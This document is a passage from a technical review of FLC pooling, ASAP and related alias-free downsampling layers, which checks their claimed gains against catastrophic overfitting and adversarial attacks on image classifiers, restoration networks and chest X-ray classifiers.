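No network collapsed during training on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The dataset is therefore useful for testing whether FLC pooling helps when training doesn't collapse.

| Downsampling | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, L∞ 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, L2 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.92 | 11.13 | 25.67 |
| Blur pooling | 52.68 | 12.43 | 26.79 |
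| Adaptive blur | 52.08 | 6.05 | 11.32 |
| Wavelet pooling | 55.08 | 13.76 | 27.51 |
| FLC pooling | 54.66 | 15.40 | 26.30 |

FLC pooling raised accuracy by 4.3 points over ordinary downsampling under the L∞ attack and by 0.6 points under the L2 attack. Clean accuracy also rose. The larger gain under L∞ is the opposite of what the one-layer calculation predicts and of what Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba found with adversarial training, where their redesign helped mainly under L2 attacks.

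Grabinski and colleagues attribute the absence of collapse on CIFAR-100 to the larger number of classes, which they expect to delay it. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, could also explain it. The rate peaked at 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and at 0.2 for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Smaller updates might have kept the ordinary network stable on CIFAR-10 too.

CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet photographs. On this dataset, the ordinary network fell to 1.31% accuracy under PGD, while early stopping reached 27.55% and FLC pooling 36.28%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher, at 30.76% for early stopping and 49.61% for FLC pooling. The FLC pooling figure is even higher than its 38.39% under one-step FGSM. These AutoAttack results are inconsistent with the others, because AutoAttack is an ensemble that includes two improved versions of PGD and should not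 be so much weaker than PGD or FGSM.

Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack's designers optimized it for the two CIFAR datasets. That seems insufficient to explain a 13-point gap on images of the same size and kind, since AutoAttack adjusts its own step size. A mistake in the evaluation, such as scaling the pixel values differently, is at least as likely. Whatever the cause, the FLC network's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 36.28%, because PGD found successful perturbations for all the other images.

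On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling, trained with FGSM at a budget of 4/255 for 150 epochs, reached 63.52% clean and 27.29% robust accuracy. The paper compares this with Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which reached 55.62% and 26.24%, and with two networks from training that takes more compute, which reached 62.56% and 29.22%, and 64.02% and 34.96%. The robust accuracy column is labelled PGD, but the caption refers to AutoAttack, and the comparison figures come from RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack. If the FLC figure is for PGD, its one-point lead over Wong and colleagues could easily disappear under AutoAttack.

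The eight-point lead in clean accuracy is harder to dismiss, but may come from longer training. Grabinski and colleagues report that training took 67 minutes per epoch, or about a week for 150 epochs. Wong and colleagues trained an ImageNet network in 12 hours, though with a smaller budget of 2/255 and on different hardware. The comparison doesn't include a ResNet-50 with ordinary downsampling trained for the same 150 epochs, so it can't isolate the effect of the pooling.

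### Putting the folded frequencies back

An experiment in the appendix of the 2022 paper is directly relevant to whether aliasing causes the collapse. To test whether FLC pooling discards detail that the network needs, Grabinski and colleagues added a second path beside it. One version of this path removes the low frequencies, keeps every second sample of what remains, and adds the result to the FLC output. The other version adds the ordinary downsampled map instead.

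The first version restores the high frequencies that FLC pooling removes. In the 8 by 8 example, these are 0.1 · cos(2π · 3n/8) + 0.1 · (−1)^(m+n). Keeping every second sample gives 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 in each row. Adding this to the FLC output of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, which is the aliased result of a bare stride. The same holds for any map, because discarding samples is a linear operation and the low and high frequencies add up to the original.

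| Downsampling in PreAct ResNet-18 | Clean (%) | PGD, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FLC pooling | 84.81 | 38.41 |
| FLC pooling plus high frequencies | 85.38 | 38.02 |
| FLC pooling plus ordinary downsampling | 85.37 | 38.30 |

Restoring the folded frequencies hardly changed robustness. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the extra detail does not justify the extra computation, but the result is also strong evidence against their explanation of why FLC pooling works. If those frequencies had caused the collapse, restoring them should have made it happen again.

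The networks with a second path are 0.004 megabytes larger, so they may contain a few learned weights that change the balance between the paths. The paper also reports only one result for each version, and a run can avoid the collapse by chance. Even so, these networks had access to aliased detail throughout training and stayed as robust as the network without it. Some other difference from the ordinary network may matter more, such as the position of the pooling step relative to the convolutions.

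*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes FGSM training on filtered CIFAR-10 images. The filter uses the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and keeps only a square block of the lowest frequencies. Training on the original images led to a collapse at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but removing a few of the highest frequencies prevented it. Frequencies below the filter's cutoff but above the Nyquist frequency after downsampling could still alias. The paper notes the similarity to FLC and blur pooling, but finds that the features responsible for the collapse do not always involve very high frequencies or aliasing.

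*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a larger convolution stride, smooth activation functions, masking some of the pixels and regularizing the first layer's weights can all counter the collapse. A larger stride discards more samples, so more frequencies alias unless the weights have already smoothed the feature map. If aliasing causes the collapse, a larger stride should make it worse. But a larger stride also gives the network fewer positions at which to respond to fine patterns, and this loss of detail might help with or without aliasing.

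### Three runs of each network

The 2022 tables report one figure per network, without the spread across runs. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds per network, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images. They tested ordinary downsampling, FLC pooling and ASAP, which smooths the cropped spectrum to reduce ringing. The table gives averages and standard deviations at a budget of 8/255.

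| Network | Downsampling | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 78.85 ± 1.74 | 34.49 ± 2.68 | 21.14 ± 14.88 |
| ResNet-18 | FLC | 79.77 ± 0.49 | 34.37 ± 1.07 | 32.23 ± 0.68 |
| ResNet-18 | ASAP | 79.59 ± 0.64 | 35.13 ± 0.75 | 32.65 ± 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Ordinary | 79.42 ± 0.34 | 39.18 ± 7.15 | 23.36 ± 16.35 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | FLC | 82.94 ± 0.89 | 39.23 ± 0.32 | 29.69 ± 11.81 |
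| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | ASAP | 83.63 ± 0.14 | 39.67 ± 0.28 | 37.62 ± 0.24 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 77.92 ± 0.19 | 31.74 ± 0.56 | 32.52 ± 0.35 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | FLC | 79.99 ± 0.09 | 36.39 ± 0.74 | 33.15 ± 0.19 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | ASAP | 79.91 ± 0.17 | 36.25 ± 0.20 | 33.20 ± 0.14 |

The ordinary PreAct ResNet-18, which had 0.16% PGD accuracy in 2022, did not collapse in any of the three runs in 2023. It averaged 32.52%, only 0.63 points below the version with FLC pooling. Yet both papers report the same schedule for this network, with 300 epochs, batches of 512 images and a peak learning rate of 0.2. The FLC version's results also changed, from 84.81% clean and 38.41% PGD accuracy in 2022 to 79.99% and 33.15% in 2023. Some other part of the procedure must have differed, and it affected the ordinary network far more than the choice of pooling did in 2023. One candidate is the attack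 step size, which only the earlier paper specifies.

The large standard deviations indicate that some runs failed. With three runs, the average and standard deviation are enough to reconstruct the likely results, assuming that two runs agreed and one did much worse. For the ordinary ResNet-18, this gives two runs near 31.7% and one near 0.1%. For the ordinary Wide-ResNet-50-2, it gives two near 34.9% and one near 0.2%. For the FLC version of the same network, it gives two near 38% and one near 13%. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the number of runs. The alternative formula puts the three failed runs at about 4%, 4% and 16%.)

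By this reconstruction, ordinary downsampling failed in two of nine runs, FLC pooling in one of nine and ASAP in none. These are far too few failures to show that FLC pooling prevents collapse. If three failures were distributed at random among the 18 ordinary and FLC runs, at least two would be in ordinary networks half the time. The FLC failure was apparently less complete, which would fit a protective effect, but it is only one run.

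FLC pooling seems to bring a small gain when training doesn't fail. In the reconstructed successful runs, it beats ordinary downsampling under PGD by about 0.5 points for ResNet-18 and three points for Wide-ResNet-50-2. Together with the gains of 0.63 points for PreAct ResNet-18 and 4.3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, these results fairly consistently show a modest improvement. Clean accuracy also rose, by up to 3.5 points.

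The PGD attack in the repetition may have been weak. The ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 was slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should normally reduce accuracy at least as much. The repetition does not include AutoAttack, so it does not show how much of the small advantage would remain under a stronger test.

Claims about FLC pooling have since become more cautious in places. The title of the 2022 paper presents it as a remedy for catastrophic overfitting, and the text says it prevents the collapse. Grabinski's 2025 thesis mostly says it reduces the risk, though one passage still describes the collapse as effectively avoided. In September 2025, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues posted a revised version of *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* whose new abstract emphasizes more stable features and robustness to corruptions and attacks, and does not mention catastrophic overfitting.

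All these FLC and ASAP results under FGSM training come from the group that developed the methods. The 2025 chest X-ray classifier uses ASAP to improve its explanations, not to resist attacks. An informative replication would need more seeds and budgets above 9/255, the limit that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found for random-start FGSM training with ordinary downsampling. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* (2025), which studies the same collapse, reports five seeds at each of several budgets. Testing FLC pooling the same way would show whether it raises the budget at which training fails.

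### Cheaper and stronger alternatives

Even in its best published runs, FLC pooling is less robust than several methods that don't change downsampling. Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM training, with the same attack step of 10/255, reached 46.06% accuracy under a PGD attack. The FLC version of PreAct ResNet-18 reached 38.41% under an attack with the same number of steps and restarts, and its clean accuracy was only one point higher. The main difference in procedure is the length of training. Grabinski's ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 collapsed after about 180 epochs, so a long schedule creates much of the problem that FLC pooling was meant to solve.

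*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* reports 49.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 46.4% under AutoAttack for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, N-FGSM and GradAlign reached about 48% under AutoAttack. Even plain FGSM training reached 37.28% when they selected the best checkpoint, slightly more than the FLC network's 36.69%. Training procedures differ across these results, so small differences mean little, but the gap of roughly ten points between the FLC network and the stronger methods is harder to explain that way.

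Wide networks do not require special pooling either. *Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the ConvergeSmooth method prevented the collapse in WideResNet-34-10 and made the network about as robust as PGD training did, in less time.

Grabinski and colleagues also timed several methods on the same graphics card, using PreAct ResNet-18. Their table lists AutoAttack accuracies of 11.82% for FGSM with early stopping and 38.41% for FLC pooling, but these are the PGD accuracies from their main results. This report uses the correct AutoAttack values, 3.76% and 36.69%. Other entries in the AutoAttack column could have the same mistake.

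| Training | Seconds per epoch | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, early stopping | 27.3 | 82.88 | 3.76 |
| FGSM with FLC pooling | 34.5 | 84.81 | 36.69 |
| PGD | 115.4 | 83.11 | 40.35 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 179.4 | 82.61 | 49.43 |
| TRADES | 219.4 | 81.49 | 46.91 |

Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the network's weights as well as the images during training, while TRADES adds a loss term that balances clean and robust accuracy. FLC pooling lengthened each epoch of FGSM training by about a quarter, but training was still 3.3 times as fast as with PGD. On ImageNet, epochs took the same time with and without FLC pooling.

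The method saves time over PGD, but total training time depends on the number of epochs as well as the time per epoch. At 34.5 seconds each, 300 epochs take almost three hours. Wong and colleagues' FGSM training took six minutes, though on different hardware.

The gap to the strongest current models is even wider. In 2023, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reported 63.7% AutoAttack accuracy for an improved residual architecture trained with 500,000 extra images. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.3%. FLC pooling's best result is 38.37%, from a WideResNet-28-10 trained on less data and with an attack that takes much less compute. Grabinski's thesis reports that FLC pooling and ASAP also improve PGD training, so the layer might still help stronger methods.

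## Robustness of alias-free pooling without adversarial training

Adversarial training changes a network's features as well as its robustness, so it can hide or exaggerate what a pooling layer contributes. To test more directly whether removing aliasing weakens attacks, one can change only the downsampling, train the network on ordinary images and then attack it. In such tests, networks using FLC pooling or its successor ASAP gained little robustness against strong attacks.

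### FLC pooling on CIFAR-10

In the 2022 paper that introduced FLC pooling, Grabinski and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. They then tested it against 20-step PGD with an L∞ budget one-eighth the usual size.

| Downsampling | Clean (%) | FGSM, L∞ 8/255 (%) | PGD, L∞ 1/255 (%) | PGD, L2 0.5 (%) | Corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.08 | 34.08 | 7.15 | 6.68 | 74.38 |
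| FLC pooling | 94.66 | 34.65 | 10.00 | 11.27 | 74.70 |

FLC pooling raised accuracy under L∞ PGD by less than three percentage points. Grabinski and colleagues call the gain marginal and conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust without adversarial training.

The measured L2 gain is larger, but part of it is spurious. Every perturbation within the L∞ budget of 1/255 is also within the L2 budget of 0.5, so the FLC network's true accuracy under the L2 budget is at most the 10.00% measured under the L∞ attack. The L2 attack must therefore have missed some perturbations that the L∞ attack found.

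Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's redesigned ResNet-50 gained 50 points on the same dataset at twice this L∞ budget, also under 20 steps of PGD. The architectures differ, but such a large gap suggests that most of the redesign's gain came from its other changes, such as filtering around every ReLU. FLC pooling does not address aliasing from the ReLUs.

### Ringing and the Hamming window

A sharp cutoff in the frequency domain causes ripples near edges, known as ringing, because the corresponding sinc filter has alternating positive and negative weights.

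Take a row with an abrupt edge, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. FLC pooling turns it into

0.25, −0.10, 0.75, 1.10.

Two of the values lie outside the original range of 0 to 1. (Because the row wraps around, there is another edge between the last sample and the first.) When Grabinski and colleagues used FLC pooling to shrink a photograph of a zebra repeatedly, ripples appeared around the animal's head.

Their 2023 remedy, ASAP, multiplies the centred spectrum by a Hamming window and then crops it as FLC pooling does. For a row of N samples, the window is

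H(n) = α − (1 − α) · cos(2πn/N), with α = 25/46 ≈ 0.54.

Here n runs from 0 to N, and frequency zero sits in the middle, at n = N/2, where the window equals 1. At the edges of the cropped region the window has fallen to 0.54, so the cut is less abrupt. An image gets the product of two such windows, one for each direction. In the example, the window multiplies the one remaining wave by 0.87, and the output becomes

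0.28, −0.02, 0.72, 1.02.

The overshoot has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02.

Multiplying the spectrum by the window H is equivalent to blurring the original map with the weights 0.23, 0.54, 0.23 in each direction. ASAP is therefore FLC pooling preceded by a light blur, almost identical to Zhang's ¼, ½, ¼. This blur removes nearly half the amplitude of waves just below the new Nyquist frequency.

The blur also shrinks the negative weights that an L∞ attacker can exploit. In one direction, the seven central weights let an attacker change an output by 1.20ε, down from 1.35ε with the sharp cut alone. ASAP could therefore be slightly more robust than FLC pooling, even though neither method causes aliasing.

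### An aliasing measure of exactly zero

Grabinski and colleagues report an average aliasing measure over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of 0.26 with max pooling, 0.17 with striding alone, and 0 with both FLC pooling and ASAP. FLC pooling scores 0 automatically because the measure's alias-free reference uses the same sharp frequency cut.

ASAP cannot score exactly zero under that definition, because its window weakens frequencies that the reference keeps at full strength. For the row with the edge, the one-dimensional measure is 0.27 for a bare stride and 0.09 for ASAP. According to the caption, the values are zero because the methods are free of aliasing, so the zero for ASAP was probably inferred rather than computed. ASAP is indeed free of aliasing, since it removes every frequency above the new Nyquist frequency before it can fold, but the measure counts any departure from the sharp cut, including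 harmless blurring.

The paper also argues that ASAP preserves an image's power spectrum better than FLC pooling. The average spectral differences are 185 for ASAP and 240 for FLC pooling, but their standard deviations exceed 27,000, so this comparison provides no real support for the claim.

### Five runs of each network

Grabinski and colleagues then trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each, using the same settings for every pooling method. They attacked the networks with FGSM and with APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for APGD.

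| Network | Downsampling | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | APGD (%) | Corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.03 | 78.62 | 72.49 ± 0.67 | 76.93 |
| ResNet-18 | FLC | 93.12 | 78.92 | 74.17 ± 0.60 | 78.59 |
| ResNet-18 | ASAP | 93.12 | 79.08 | 75.06 ± 0.76 | 78.68 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Ordinary | 94.33 | 77.92 | 69.36 ± 1.20 | 77.08 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | FLC | 94.33 | 75.41 | 66.30 ± 0.87 | 79.33 |
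| WideResNet-50-2 | ASAP | 94.51 | 77.22 | 71.24 ± 1.86 | 79.90 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 92.91 | 79.74 | 68.75 ± 0.54 | 75.67 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | FLC | 92.91 | 77.68 | 65.95 ± 1.97 | 78.34 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | ASAP | 93.19 | 77.88 | 67.98 ± 0.90 | 78.91 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Ordinary | 94.72 | 80.04 | 75.55 ± 0.59 | 71.33 |
| MobileNet-v2 | FLC | 94.30 | 80.81 | 77.65 ± 0.53 | 71.43 |
| MobileNet-v2 | ASAP | 94.49 | 81.12 | 78.24 ± 0.44 | 71.57 |

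The paper does not state the attack budget for these results, but it must have been very small, because the ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 kept 68.75% accuracy under APGD, whereas the same architecture kept only 7.15% under PGD at 1/255 in the 2022 test. The two tests also used different training recipes, so only comparisons within the table mean much.

Ordinary downsampling was more robust than ASAP under FGSM in WideResNet-50-2 and PreAct ResNet-18, and under APGD in PreAct ResNet-18. According to the paper's text, ASAP's gain under APGD is more than 2.5 points for every network except PreAct ResNet-18, but the gain for WideResNet-50-2 is 1.88 points, with a standard deviation about as large.

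FLC pooling provides the cleaner test of the hypothesis because it adds no extra blur. Under APGD, it helped two networks by about two points and hurt the other two by about three. Averaged over all four, it was half a point worse than ordinary downsampling. ASAP beat FLC pooling in every network, by two points on average. FLC pooling had already removed the aliasing, so ASAP's extra gain must come from its window, through weaker ringing, the loss of fine detail, or both.

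Accuracy on corrupted images improved more consistently. ASAP gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points in the three residual networks, though almost nothing in MobileNet-v2.

### ImageNet under weak and strong attacks

On ImageNet, the choice of attack makes an enormous difference. All attacks in the table have a budget of 1/255.

| Network | Downsampling | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | APGD (%) | Corrupted images (%) |
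|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.56 | 21.20 | 0.01 | 34.37 |
| ResNet-18 | FLC | 69.16 | 35.21 | 0.32 | 40.19 |
| ResNet-18 | ASAP | 69.53 | 36.44 | 0.31 | 40.33 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.85 | 36.00 | 0.07 | 40.80 |
| ResNet-50 | FLC | 77.13 | 59.05 | 0.53 | 50.51 |
| ResNet-50 | ASAP | 77.12 | 57.72 | 0.67 | 50.76 |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 77.25 | 38.66 | 0.04 | 46.09 |
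| ResNet-101 | FLC | 78.16 | 58.49 | 1.26 | 52.91 |
| ResNet-101 | ASAP | 78.11 | 59.56 | 1.32 | 53.13 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Ordinary | 71.36 | 14.29 | 0.00 | 34.13 |
| MobileNet-v2 | FLC | 66.81 | 25.21 | 0.26 | 34.70 |
| MobileNet-v2 | ASAP | 66.83 | 25.58 | 0.29 | 35.10 |

Under FGSM, FLC pooling raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 23 percentage points. Under APGD, the ordinary, FLC and ASAP versions all misclassified more than 99% of the images. If the test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the ordinary network classified about 35 correctly, the FLC network about 265 and the ASAP network about 335.

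Comparing the two attacks shows that, for at least 57% of the images, the ASAP network can be fooled by a perturbation within the budget that FGSM misses. For the ordinary network, that share is 36%. The ASAP network's apparent robustness to FGSM therefore consists almost entirely of cases in which a single gradient step fails. Grabinski and colleagues describe its APGD accuracies as significantly higher than the baseline's, which is true only in relative terms.

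Even the FGSM and corruption gains may not come from the pooling. The ordinary networks use pretrained weights downloaded from PyTorch, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the FLC and ASAP versions themselves, once each, following the original designers' procedures. The MobileNet-v2 results suggest that this difference in training matters, since the alias-free versions lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet but at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, where all the networks had the same training.

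ResNet-50's ten-point gain on corrupted images is also far larger than any gain in the CIFAR-10 comparison or the 2.5-point gain from Zhang's blur. Differences in training may explain part of the ten points, as they did in the tests by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 alongside the alias-free versions would show how much of the gain comes from the pooling.

### Why filters help more against noise than against attacks

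Some improvement on noisy images is what signal theory predicts. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove that filtering before downsampling by a factor of s in each direction reduces the noise energy per output pixel at least in proportion to 1/s²:

noise energy per output pixel ≤ C · σ²/s²,

where σ² is the variance of the input noise and C does not depend on s. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The filter must be linear, its width must grow in proportion to s, and its response must fall off quickly enough at high frequencies.

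The proof relies on the errors being independent, so that positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the input noise has variance σ² and the filter has weights hᵢ, the output noise has variance σ² · Σhᵢ². Discarding samples afterwards does not change the variance of those that remain. Averaging each s by s block uses s² weights of 1/s², so Σhᵢ² = 1/s². For s = 2, this reduces noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to 4/255, while striding without a filter leaves it at 8/255.

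FLC pooling does not satisfy the theorem's condition on the filter, because its response stays at 1 up to the cutoff. But independent noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, and FLC pooling keeps a quarter of them, so it also reduces the noise energy to a quarter.

An attacker can prevent the cancellation by giving all the errors the same sign. Raising every pixel by 8/255 raises every average by 8/255, however large the blocks are. After three rounds of averaging two-by-two blocks, the standard deviation of the random noise falls to 1/255, while the uniform change stays at 8/255. A real network also has weights and nonlinear steps between these rounds, but the attacker can adapt the perturbation to them.

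Kim and colleagues also give a worst-case bound. A perturbation can change the average of k values by at most its Euclidean length divided by √k, and a uniform perturbation reaches this limit. For a two-by-two block, this gives the same factor of two against an L2 attacker as the earlier one-layer calculation. The rest of their study concerns Gaussian noise, and they list adversarial perturbations among the problems it does not cover.

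Their experiments tested an early filter against noise by replacing the max pooling near the input of ResNet-50 models with average pooling. They fine-tuned or trained the models on five small image collections. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on noisy photographs of aircraft, but hardly changed on noisy photographs of birds, going from 26.1% to 26.8%. Using average pooling in all the later downsampling layers as well added little, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing noise before the network has processed it.

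### Attacks on image restoration

Alias-free pooling is harder to use in networks that sharpen or clean up photographs, because they need the fine detail it discards. *Beware of Aliases* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues, 2024) tested two such networks, the transformer Restormer and the convolutional network NAFNet. Both shrink their feature maps by distributing each two-by-two block over four channels. This loses no information, but each channel by itself is an aliased copy of the original.

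Their replacement splits a map into a low-frequency part, downsampled much as in FLC pooling, and a high-frequency remainder, which still goes through the ordinary rearrangement. It then adds the two:

output = (1 − α) · low + α · high.

The network learns α, which starts at 0.3 to favour the low frequencies. A matching layer later enlarges the maps. The resulting design still allows aliasing, although it contains an alias-free path.

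Agnihotri and colleagues trained the networks to remove blur from photographs and then attacked them with a budget of about 8/255. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels for pixel values between 0 and 1, where MSE is the mean squared error. A higher PSNR is better, and a drop of 10 decibels means the MSE is ten times as large.

| Network | PSNR without attack | PSNR after 20 steps of PGD |
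|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 7.58 |
| Restormer, FLC pooling | 23.85 | 14.66 |
| Restormer, split pooling | 29.95 | 9.45 |
| Restormer, split pooling and matching enlargement | 26.99 | 18.86 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 5.95 |
| NAFNet, split pooling and matching enlargement | 30.46 | 5.12 |
| NAFNet, the same, with high frequencies dropped at random | 29.58 | 13.04 |

The full modification reduced Restormer's typical error under attack from about 107 to 29 levels on the 256-level scale, but almost doubled its error without an attack, from about 6 to 11 levels. A network can gain some stability simply by restoring less. For example, a network that returned its blurry input unchanged would pass on an attacker's eight-level change without amplifying it. A fair control would therefore be an ordinary Restormer that restores unattacked images equally poorly.

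The NAFNet results count against aliasing as the explanation. With the alias-free path alone, the network did slightly worse under attack than the original. It improved only when the downsampling layers also dropped the high-frequency part in 30% of cases, which teaches a network not to depend on fine detail.

The modifications helped less in denoising. After 20 steps of PGD, the full modification raised Restormer's PSNR from 25.01 to 25.31 dB but lowered NAFNet's from 27.96 to 24.58 dB. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to the high frequencies that their method preserves, which are largely noise in a noisy photograph. They did not use a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could account for some of the gains in deblurring. PGD and CosPGD, a variant for tasks with an output at every pixel, gave similar results on the other deblurring networks but differed by 2 dB on the most stable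 Restormer, so at least one of them did not find the worst perturbation.

### Cleaner explanations of chest X-rays

Arya and colleagues (2025) use alias-free pooling in chest X-ray classifiers to keep aliasing out of the maps that explain each diagnosis, rather than for robustness. The classifiers are B-cos networks, which are built to act, for any given image, like a single set of weights on the pixels. Multiplying these weights by the pixel values gives a map of how much each pixel contributed to the diagnosis. Because the map comes directly from the network's computation, aliasing shows up in it as a grid.

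Arya and colleagues replaced the strided convolutions with ordinary ones followed by either ASAP or blur pooling, and the grid disappeared. They then compared the highlighted areas with boxes radiologists had drawn around signs of pneumonia. In ResNet-50, the average overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) rose from 4.7% to 9.6% with ASAP and 10.6% with blur pooling. Accuracy fell slightly, from 80.5% to 79.9% and 79.2%. However, the share of positive evidence inside the boxes also fell, from 24.1% to 21.1% and 20.1%, so localization did not improve by every measure.

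On a dataset with 14 kinds of findings, the change reduced performance more clearly. The overlap more than doubled, but mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks images for each finding, fell from 53.5% to about 48% with either method. Blur pooling improved the explanations about as much as ASAP did, even though it leaves some aliasing in place.
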